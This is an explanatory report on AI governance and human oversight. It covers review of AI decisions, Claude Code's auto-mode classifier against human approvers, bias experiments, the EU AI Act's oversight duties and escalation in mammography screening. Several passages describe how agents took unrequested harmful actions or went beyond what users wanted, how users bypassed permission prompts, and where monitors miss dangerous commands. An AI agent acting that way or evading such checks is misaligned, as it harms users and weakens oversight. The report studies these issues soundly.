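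Nahar and colleagues suspected that data scientists associated responsible AI with news stories about race and gender, and dismissed it when their model involved neither. So they built a tool that generates surprising, specific stories about severe harm the user's own system could cause. In one story, a maintenance system learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessibility lift, delays its repairs and leaves a disabled employee trapped inside.

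In an experiment with 29 practitioners, those who read these stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. This suggests that lack of interest was a large part of the problem, because reading a story doesn't teach anyone how to run a fairness test. But the stories also gave people examples to build on, so some of the improvement may have come from information rather than interest. The experiment measured immediate reactions and didn't track whether anyone changed a product.

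*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) is a study of a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units. Five of the nine researchers work at LVMH, the luxury-goods group. Starting in June 2024, the researchers interviewed staff, collected written answers and reviewed documents about selected AI systems, but had no direct access to code or system data.

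The company had a charter of principles that formally applied to every unit, and it provided tools for testing fairness and explaining models. However, it was still developing a way to check whether units complied. Some units included fairness in their evaluations, while others looked only at performance. Teams often couldn't find out which measures mattered for their system. High-risk projects often had no single escalation route, and a unit might deal with an incident without telling the others. An insurer organised like this could correct the date error in home claims and then make the same mistake in motor claims.

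Jafari Meimandi and colleagues recommend minimum practices for all units, with central tools and some local freedom, but they haven't tested whether this works better. Both workplace studies show that a firm can have policies, tools and expert help and still get little responsible-AI work from its project teams. Each study covers a single organisation, so they can't show how common these problems are.

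### The case for waiting

Firms usually learn which controls they need by using a system. Before launch, the home insurer might have written rules to stop its model treating some neighbourhoods unfairly, but it would probably not have guessed that the model would misread a plumber's date. Early rules can also do harm. Stanford HAI cites recent studies in which training techniques meant to improve one aspect of responsible AI consistently made others worse. For example, gains in privacy can reduce fairness. More than 100 of the papers Deng and colleagues reviewed found existing policies and tools too abstract for real projects, which is a likely result of writing rules before anyone knows how people will use the AI.

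Delaying governance also seems to carry little risk if failures are rare, and only about 8 per cent of firms in the Stanford HAI survey reported an AI incident. Most firms with immature governance apparently had no incident that year, and they benefited from AI sooner. On this view, the technology companies that manage risks as they arise are behaving sensibly if they correct mistakes quickly.

This argument works only when waiting is expected to save more than the harm it allows. Suppose a control costs the insurer £200,000, and there is an even chance that a year's experience would show it to be the wrong one. Waiting a year then saves an expected £100,000 of wasted work. Waiting is the better choice if the model wrongly refuses 20 claims of £2,000 in that year, because the harm is £40,000, but it is a mistake if the model wrongly refuses 100, because the harm is £200,000.

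The insurer can't tell which situation it is in unless someone checks a sample of the refusals. Its accounts would also be misleading, because customers bear the harm and the insurer saves £2,000 on every wrong refusal that nobody appeals.

The 8 per cent figure has the same weakness, as it covers only known incidents. Another 5 per cent of respondents didn't know whether their firm had had one. Other surveys give much higher figures. According to Neely, 36 per cent of the companies in EY's September survey had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects. EY's survey with Oxford Economics found that 99 per cent of organisations had experienced at least one agent problem or near miss that needed intervention. These surveys counted different things, so they don't prove that 8 per cent is too low.

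Formal assurance reviews provide better evidence. In EY's September survey, 92 per cent of the organisations that conducted them on AI deployments found problems, and Neely reports that the reviews changed deployment decisions. EY sells assurance services, some of the problems may have been minor, and firms may send their riskiest systems for review. The rate among unreviewed systems could therefore be much lower, but it is unlikely to be close to zero.

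Critics of waiting also argue that controls cost more to add later, especially once agents have access to a firm's systems. This is plausible, although neither the surveys nor the two workplace studies measured the extra cost. Before launch, the insurer can keep an agent out of the payment system by changing a setting. A year later, three departments may depend on the agent's payments. To remove its access, the insurer would have to find out which tasks would stop, get staff to do them and check what the agent had already paid. Some controls may instead become cheaper. Among Stanford HAI's respondents, 36 per cent named gaps in responsible-AI tools and controls as an obstacle to scaling agents, and 28 per cent named an immature market of suppliers, so a firm that waits may be able to buy controls that it would have to build today.

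But a firm can't create logs afterwards. If the insurer doesn't record which documents an agent read in March, it can't recover that information in June. The insurer therefore has a much stronger case for delaying a detailed fairness rule, which it could write better after a year of use, than for delaying the logs and sample checks that would give it the evidence to write that rule.

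## Does human review catch the errors of AI systems?

Human review catches some AI errors, but in several experiments people missed most errors or adopted the system's bias. In the largest test of a coding agent, reviewers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. People probably do better when they have time, their own evidence and the authority to overrule the system, but organisations rely on these conditions far more often than anyone has tested them.

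### Four forms of review

An organisation can review an AI system before launch, before each decision takes effect, while the system is working, or afterwards. The home insurer could use all four on its claims model and its payment agent:

- **Assessment before deployment:** The insurer collects several hundred old claims whose correct outcome it knows. It runs the model on them, counts the wrong answers for each type of claim and customer, and decides whether to launch the model, change it or drop it.
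- **Approval of each decision:** The model proposes a refusal, and the claims software holds it. A clerk compares it with the file, then approves it, changes it or passes it to a colleague. The customer hears nothing until the clerk has acted.
- **Sampling afterwards:** Each week the insurer draws a random sample of finished claims. A specialist decides each one again from the original documents, ideally without seeing the model's answer. The insurer repairs the wrong decisions and looks for the same mistakes in the claims it didn't sample.
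- **Live supervision:** The agent makes payments without asking, while an employee watches a display of them. An alarm draws her attention to unusual payments, and she can pause the agent or cut off its access to the bank account.

Each form of review has a different weakness. An assessment can find only the errors its test cases trigger, so it will miss the model's problem with dates if every test invoice spells out the month. Approval can prevent harm but takes a person's time for every decision. Sampling takes much less time but happens too late to protect the customer. Live supervision works only if the supervisor can see the mistake and stop the agent in time.

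Many organisations mix these forms according to risk. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* describes a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which 53 per cent of respondents let agents do low-risk tasks alone but required human review of riskier actions. Another 24 per cent kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13 per cent reported fully autonomous agents. When an agent exceeded its permitted scope, 38 per cent required human approval and only 11 per cent blocked the action automatically. Most of these organisations therefore rely on a person to notice serious mistakes.

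### Assessment before launch

In EY's September survey, formal assurance reviews found problems at 92 per cent of the companies that used them. Neely does not break down how the reviews changed deployment decisions, such as how many companies delayed a launch, added a safeguard or cancelled a project. Rewording a notice to customers and abandoning a credit model both change a deployment, but they are very different outcomes.

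The 92 per cent is also a share of companies, not of AI systems. If a company reviews 20 systems and has a 12 per cent chance of finding a problem in each, its chance of finding at least one problem is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or 92 per cent. EY's result is therefore compatible with reviewers clearing nearly nine in ten systems. It does not show how many problems they missed, because finding those would require following the cleared systems after launch.

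Assessment still has a big practical advantage over the other forms of review. A reviewer can spend a week on one model, while a clerk may have only a minute for each claim. If the reviewer finds the date error, a single change to the software protects every future customer from it.

### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

The most detailed figures on approval come from Anthropic, the company behind Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs computer code. Claude Code used to ask users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode a classifier, another AI model, checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change.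 Anthropic sells the product and gains if customers can leave the agent running for longer, so it had an interest in finding that the classifier outperforms users.

Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. Such approval fatigue is plausible, but the figure alone can't establish it, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 per cent if 97 in 100 prompts were harmless.

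A controlled test gives much better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. A classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

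Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped the command, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. The testers would have added little because they mostly missed the same commands as the classifier. They caught about 15 per cent of the commands it blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed.

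The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but it can't be the main problem, because even fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may have been concentrating on the coding task.

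The test could be unfair to people, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code or data of their own to lose. A programmer protecting her employer's database might read more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Modest corrections in either direction would not remove the difference between 14 and 89 per cent.

The classifier may not do as well on subtler mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering article, describes a test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17 per cent of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier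 identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to the action. The user is better placed to judge that, so a person's approval still has some value in such cases.

The same article concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, though the controlled test suggests that few people do. In August, Anthropic still recommended that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

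Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for a closer look. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the comparison excludes sessions the safety system didn't flag.

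Many users had already found ways to bypass some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5 per cent had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. A firm that requires approval for every action may therefore get less human review than one that requires it for only a few.

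Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to approve a single action. Plans are easier to judge because they describe the purpose of the work, and users see far fewer of them. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and nobody tested them with deliberately dangerous plans, so the 39 per cent does not measure how many dangerous plans people catch.

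### Watching and interrupting

Some users replace approval with live supervision as they gain experience. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, and that this rises to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more. The study, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces, found that people with about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. (A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.)

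The study describes this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favourable account, pointing out that experienced users give the agent much more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

Either description could be right, depending on how long the turns are. If experienced users set tasks that take twice as long, 9 interruptions in 100 turns is slightly fewer per hour of work than 5 in 100. Users also interrupt for reasons other than errors, such as having a better idea. The figures show that some people who approve automatically still pay attention, but not how many harmful actions they stop in time.

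### Reviewing recommendations about people

It is often harder to tell whether someone should have got a job or a loan than whether a command deletes a database. Researchers therefore often test whether reviewers correct a system that favours one group.

One of the largest such experiments, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first had members of the public do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models left both out. Each professional then chose one person from each of 12 pairs as an employee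 or borrower, with advice from one of the two kinds of AI or with none. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had performed well.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

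Yet the professionals often did not follow the AI's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, slightly more often than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice algorithm aversion, roughly the opposite of automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following the AI every time. Reviewers can therefore reject much of a system's useful advice and still adopt its biases.

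The payments may explain part of the result. The professionals were paid for choosing good performers but not for choosing fairly, and the generic models were more accurate in the researchers' checks, at over 91 per cent compared with 84.5 per cent. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Some may have noticed the bias and accepted it. More training in spotting bias would not help with that, but changing what the employer rewards might.

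A newer experiment found that people followed AI advice much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI advice. They chose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). When they had no AI advice, or the AI was neutral, they picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI was moderately biased, they followed its preference, whichever group it favoured.

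People followed severely biased AI hiring recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. In some conditions, even people who rated the AI as poor or unimportant shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points.

Differences in study design probably explain much of the gap between 55 and 90 per cent. In the hiring study, the candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little reason to resist the AI's suggestion. In the European study, the applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and the professionals had their own views on which of these mattered.

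Because the candidates in the hiring study were equally qualified, no single choice between them was wrong. The bias appears only in the pattern, for example if white candidates are chosen in 90 of 100 such cases. An employee who approves one recommendation at a time can't see this, however careful she is. Someone has to add up the results of many decisions, so reviewing a sample of them is a better check for discrimination than approving each one individually.

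### When overriding makes things worse

The number of decisions that reviewers change doesn't show on its own whether review works, though organisations sometimes cite it as proof. Suppose the insurer's model refuses 100 claims, 10 of them wrongly, and the clerks overturn 12 refusals, 5 that were wrong and 7 that were right. The insurer now has 12 wrong decisions instead of 10, because five valid claims are still refused and seven invalid ones are now paid. It might still prefer this outcome if refusing a valid claim is worse than paying an invalid one.

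In one trial reported in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, judges followed a risk-assessment tool's advice 70 per cent of the time. Another study in the review found that some judges outperform the algorithm. When researchers gave a model additional information, it predicted the decisions of these better judges more accurately and those of the weaker judges less accurately, so the better judges probably used that information well. In sentencing, however, race, age, marital status and employment all predicted when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice, and Black defendants received longer sentences.

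Reviewers may also intervene in the wrong places. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. The coding testers similarly did worst on the commands that the classifier had missed.

### Staff for 10,000 decisions a day

Suppose the insurer's models make 10,000 decisions a day, and it wants a person to spend three minutes reviewing each one. This takes 500 hours a day. If everyone could review for eight hours without a break, the insurer would need 63 people a day. At a more realistic six hours of reviewing per shift, it would need 84. If the decisions arrive every day of the year and each reviewer works 220 days, the insurer has to employ 139 people.

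With 84 reviewers on duty, each would see about 119 decisions a day. If 2 per cent of the decisions are wrong, a reviewer would see two or three errors in a shift. Finding so few errors among so many decisions would strongly encourage approval fatigue.

A manager could save money by allowing 30 seconds per decision, which would require only 14 people on duty. The insurer could still truthfully say that a person reviews every decision, but 30 seconds may not be enough time to open the original invoice.

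Sampling takes far less staff time. Checking a random 5 per cent of the day's decisions, or 500, at the same three minutes each takes 25 hours, which is a day's work for five people. The sample would contain about 10 of the day's 200 errors, so most of the affected customers would get no help unless the insurer used those 10 to find the rest. But the insurer could estimate its error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points after one day and 0.3 points after 20 days, provided that the specialists recognise the errors in the sample.

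A sensible arrangement would be to review a random sample of decisions as well as all of the riskiest ones. How well this works depends on the rule for identifying the riskiest decisions, since reviewers can't correct decisions they never see.

### Does a reviewer make a flawed system acceptable?

Ben Green, who has run experiments on how people use risk scores, argued in a 2022 paper on government algorithms that people mostly can't do what oversight rules expect of them, so the rules fail to prevent harm. He also argued that the rules make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that could not defend an algorithm on its merits can answer objections by saying that an official makes the final decision. When the algorithm causes harm, the official takes the blame, although other people chose, built and paid for it.

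Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine the justification and evidence.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, warns in *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025) that adding a person doesn't in itself ensure better outcomes and should not be a way to deflect accountability. It considers meaningful oversight possible, but only with careful design.

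The usual reply to Green is that review fails when organisations set it up badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several things reviewers need. They must know that they are allowed to override the system, and their training should include cases in which it is wrong. They need to see how confident the system is and what drove its answer when they decide. Overriding it must not damage their careers, as it could if their employer judges them by how many files they close.

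Independent evidence mattered in the claim the insurer refused, which only the employee with the original invoice judged correctly. Anthropic made its classifier similarly independent of the agent. The classifier receives the user's requests and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanation of them. In Anthropic's tests, it did worse when it was also given the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions.

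Some evidence suggests that expertise and motivation also help people avoid automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of this bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a task from their own jobs found much weaker bias or none. So some of the laboratory results critics rely on may exaggerate the problem.

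Experts can still be misled by an AI's errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. The participants in the European experiment were also professionals, and many regularly used software to support their decisions.

Green and his critics both accept that badly designed review fails, but they differ on what an organisation may assume before it has any results. Green's position is stronger here, because these experiments rarely tested whether more time, better evidence or more authority raises the share of errors that working reviewers catch. Until an organisation has its own results, it has little evidence that its reviewers are effective.

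The insurer can measure fairly cheaply how many errors its clerks catch, instead of guessing. It could plant 100 claims with known errors in their normal work over several months, and block the results from reaching any customer. If the clerks catch 40, review stops about two-fifths of such errors. The insurer could then give half the clerks the original invoices, or twice the time, and see whether they catch more. If the figure stays at 40 whatever the insurer tries, Green would be right about that system, and the insurer would have to make the model safe enough to work without the clerks or stop using it.

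### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate to the system, the people in charge must be able to:

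- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Another article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

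For other high-risk systems, the Act does not require a person to approve every decision, and it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. This flexibility is reasonable, because approving every decision would be wasteful for some systems and too weak a safeguard for others. But it also means a company could document its training, override button and named overseer without knowing whether any of them work.

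The duty to keep people aware of automation bias looks like a particularly weak safeguard. The professionals in the European experiment had received an explicit warning about discrimination, and many participants in the hiring study distrusted the AI, yet its bias still affected both groups' decisions.

It may also be difficult to prove that an overseer was biased. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. Oversight under Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and a recruitment system's provider may define fairness differently from the employer that uses it. An employee who accepts the system's ranking might be over-relying on it or might agree with the provider's definition of fairness.

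EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of its experiment, recommends more specific measures: clear guidelines on when to override the AI, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data for decision-makers on their own performance and possible biases. Monitoring outcomes matters most because it would show whether the other two measures had any effect.

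The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. They would probably not apply to the home insurer's claims model, because the only insurance uses on the Act's high-risk list are risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

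## When should an AI decision be escalated, and to whom?

An organisation should escalate an AI decision when the chance of catching a serious error justifies the reviewer's time. That chance depends on the reviewer as much as on the decision, because a more senior person with no better evidence will often make the same mistake. The best measured example is breast cancer screening in Sweden, where an AI system helped choose which scans needed a second radiologist. For AI agents, there are figures on how often they stop and ask, but not on how many mistakes this prevents.

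### Common triggers

The home insurer could use five kinds of trigger, each of which would miss some errors:

| Trigger | The insurer's rule | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the stakes | A person approves any payment above £500 | Many small wrong payments |
| Low model confidence | A specialist checks any claim the model scores below 90 per cent confidence | Confident mistakes |
| Unusual behaviour | Forty payments in an hour to one account pause the agent | Errors that look ordinary |
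| A request from the person affected | An employee rechecks any refusal a customer questions | Customers who give up |
| The agent's own doubt | The agent asks when two documents conflict | Conflicts it fails to detect |

IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints in an agent's work. Its examples include high-stakes decisions, such as final decisions in healthcare, and irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. It also lists atypical behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and limits that users set for themselves. It does not list low confidence, although it suggests showing the approver a confidence score.

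Approving every irreversible action may take less work than it sounds. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, only 0.8 per cent of nearly a million agent actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would need about eight approvals. However, an AI model classified the actions, and half of them came from software engineering. The share would be much higher for an agent whose job is to pay claims.

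The type of case can also trigger escalation. X0PA, a recruitment software company in one of IMDA's case studies, trains recruiters to look more closely at candidates with unusual careers or little recorded history, because its AI agents may misjudge them. Recruiters can do this even when the system doesn't detect that it may be wrong.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, shows how a company can avoid repeated requests for approval. According to IMDA, the agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. A user can permanently approve a type of command for a project, but a later command of that type must be approved again if it looks suspicious.

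The system should block an action that nobody should ever approve, instead of escalating it. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything above it.

### One claim from trigger to log

The trigger correctly sent the burst-pipe claim to a specialist, but the escalation failed because the specialist saw only the date the model had extracted. Suppose the insurer has since redesigned the procedure and receives a similar claim for £1,900.

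A model proposes refusing an insurance claim because the invoice appears to predate the policy. The customer's letter gives a later date, so the claims software holds the refusal and sends the file to a named specialist. She receives the letter, the original invoice and one sentence describing the conflict. The software hides the model's recommendation until she has recorded her own view, which should reduce automation bias.

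IMDA advises organisations to send reviewers short, clear requests instead of long logs. For more complex work, such as an agent's plan, it suggests letting the reviewer edit the proposal. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written reason before the reviewer approves or rejects them.

The specialist has until the end of Tuesday. If she misses the deadline, the file goes to the head of claims and the refusal stays on hold. IMDA recommends denying an agent's action by default when no approver is available. That works well for a suspicious payment, but holding a refusal still leaves the customer without her money. The insurer therefore needs a second reviewer as well as a safe default.

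On Tuesday the specialist sees "03/04" on the invoice, phones the plumber and approves the claim. The log records:

- the trigger, the model's version and its proposed decision;
- the documents the specialist opened;
- her decision and the reason for it;
- the time of each step.

Because she gives the reason as "date format", an engineer can search for other claims with the same fault.

The insurer can also use the log to check its reviewers. IMDA suggests tracking how often they override the system and how quickly they respond, since few overrides or very fast responses may indicate rubber-stamping. The override rate is more informative for escalated files, because they should contain many more errors than the rest if the trigger works. A reviewer who changes only 1 in 100 escalated files is either missing errors or receiving the wrong files.

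### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule can help an organisation choose what to escalate. It is a simplification devised here for illustration, and doesn't come from IMDA's framework or any other source. The rule is to escalate when

p × L × d > c

where p is the chance that the decision is wrong, L is the loss if it is, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and c is the cost of the review.

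Suppose a US insurer's model is wrong in 0.5 per cent of claims, each error costs $2,000 and each review costs $4. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors, a review saves an average of 0.005 × $2,000 × 0.6 = $6, so it is worth doing. If they catch only 14 per cent, about the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped in Anthropic's experiment, the average saving is $1.40, which is less than the review costs. Reviews break even when reviewers catch 40 per cent of errors.

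A good trigger can make up for weak reviewers. If 10 per cent of the files with conflicting dates are wrong, reviewing one of them saves an average of $28 even when reviewers catch only 14 per cent of errors. An insurer with weak reviewers should therefore send them fewer, riskier files while it works out how to improve the reviews. It still needs another safeguard for the decisions they don't review, such as an automatic check that compares the dates.

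### What the rule leaves out

The rule leaves out false alarms, in which a reviewer reverses a correct decision. In the example with good reviewers, each review saves $6 and costs $4, for a gain of $2. If reviewers reverse 1 in 1,000 correct decisions, and each of these mistakes also costs $2,000, the loss is $1.99 per review, which cancels almost the whole gain. When nearly all decisions are already correct, reviewers have far more chances to introduce errors than to fix them.

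Some rights also shouldn't depend on this calculation. The rule may never justify reviewing a refused claim worth only $30, but a customer with a legal right to a review must still get one. The loss has to include harm to the customer. Otherwise, the insurer might count a wrong refusal as a saving and ignore the damage from a false suspicion of fraud.

Nobody knows p for an individual decision. Many organisations would use the model's confidence as a substitute, but this works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 1 in 100 decisions made with 99 per cent confidence should be wrong. The model that misread the plumber's date might have been 99 per cent confident because the digits were legible, in which case a low-confidence trigger would not have escalated the claim. The insurer can test calibration by checking a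 random sample of decisions at each level of confidence, and should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

The rule also treats each file separately, although reviewers have limited time. Suppose a trigger sends 500 files a day to a team that can handle 400. After ten working days, 1,000 files are waiting, which is two and a half days' work. Each new file then delays others, so escalating it costs more than the reviewer's wages. If the team hurries to clear the queue, it will probably catch fewer errors. The insurer would have to add reviewers, tighten the trigger or give the model fewer decisions.

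### Which mammograms get a second radiologist

Sweden's public breast cancer screening programme has tested an escalation rule in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, half the women had this standard reading. For the other half, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10.

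*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7.2 per cent of the scans in the AI group got the top score. Radiologists in both groups could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two of them looked at the scan again and decided together whether to recall the woman for more tests. The 342 scans that the software failed to analyse went to two radiologists as usual.

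The final results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026). The number of readings comes from Hernström and colleagues.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
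| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The reading workload fell by 44 per cent, almost exactly the reduction Lång, Josefsson and colleagues had found in an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women (*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

The 12 per cent fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer of these cancers to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided in advance that they needed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, which they narrowly did. We can therefore be fairly confident that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, and may well have been better.

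The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the escalation rule. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans with scores of 8 to 10, and the radiologists could see every risk score. The marks could have helped them find more cancers even if two people had still read every scan. At least one radiologist read each scan, so the trial supports removing the second reader from lower-risk cases but not letting AI clear women by itself.

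The radiologists often overruled the system. It flagged roughly the riskiest 1 per cent of scans, and they were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of them. Hernström and colleagues credit the radiologists' final say with keeping false alarms down. There were 772 in the AI group, compared with 765 in the standard group.

The risk score was much better at identifying cancers that radiologists could find than those they would miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study, compared two versions of the same AI system. The older version, which the Swedish trial used, gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of cancers detected at screening but only 45.0 per cent of those diagnosed between screenings. The newer version raised the first figure to 93.5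 per cent and left the second almost unchanged, at 44.5 per cent. Some of the cancers diagnosed later may not have been visible at screening. Even so, a software update can change which cases a trigger selects without anyone changing the rule.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. An AI score above a set threshold then sent the scan to a consensus meeting, even if both radiologists had cleared it. This design saves less reading time, but it keeps the radiologists' first judgements independent of the AI. The insurer could choose between these designs depending on whether it mainly wants to save clerks' time or find errors they have missed.

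The cancer-screening researchers could use biopsies and a cancer registry to find out which decisions were wrong, including many that nobody had questioned at the time. Few businesses can check their decisions this way. An insurer that never rechecks the claims it didn't escalate can't tell whether its trigger escalates the right ones.

### When an agent stops by itself

An AI agent can escalate a decision by stopping to ask its user. According to the software company Cosmic, Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4 per cent of turns on the most complex tasks, while people interrupted it in 7.1 per cent.

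Most of these stops were not safety checks. Anthropic lists the common reasons across tasks of all kinds:

- 35 per cent offered the user a choice between approaches.
- 21 per cent sought test results or diagnostic information.
- 13 per cent clarified a vague or incomplete request.
- 12 per cent asked for missing passwords or access.
- 11 per cent sought approval before an action.

Clarifying a request can still prevent harm, as when an agent asks which database to clear and so may avoid deleting the wrong one. But Anthropic warned that the agent might ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and the study didn't measure how many errors the stops prevented. To measure this, researchers could give the agent tasks with hidden conflicts and count how often it stopped before making a mistake.

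How often these stops occur also depends on the product's settings. In Claude Code, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*. The February figures date from before auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans, so the agent may now ask less often.

If the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the total. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question.

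This fallback is sensible when the classifier lacks information. For example, a programmer may know that a server belongs to her company while the classifier treats it as external. The fallback protects less well against dangerous actions, since testers in Anthropic's earlier experiment approved about 85 per cent of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. People might pay more attention to a request that follows several blocks, but that experiment didn't test this.

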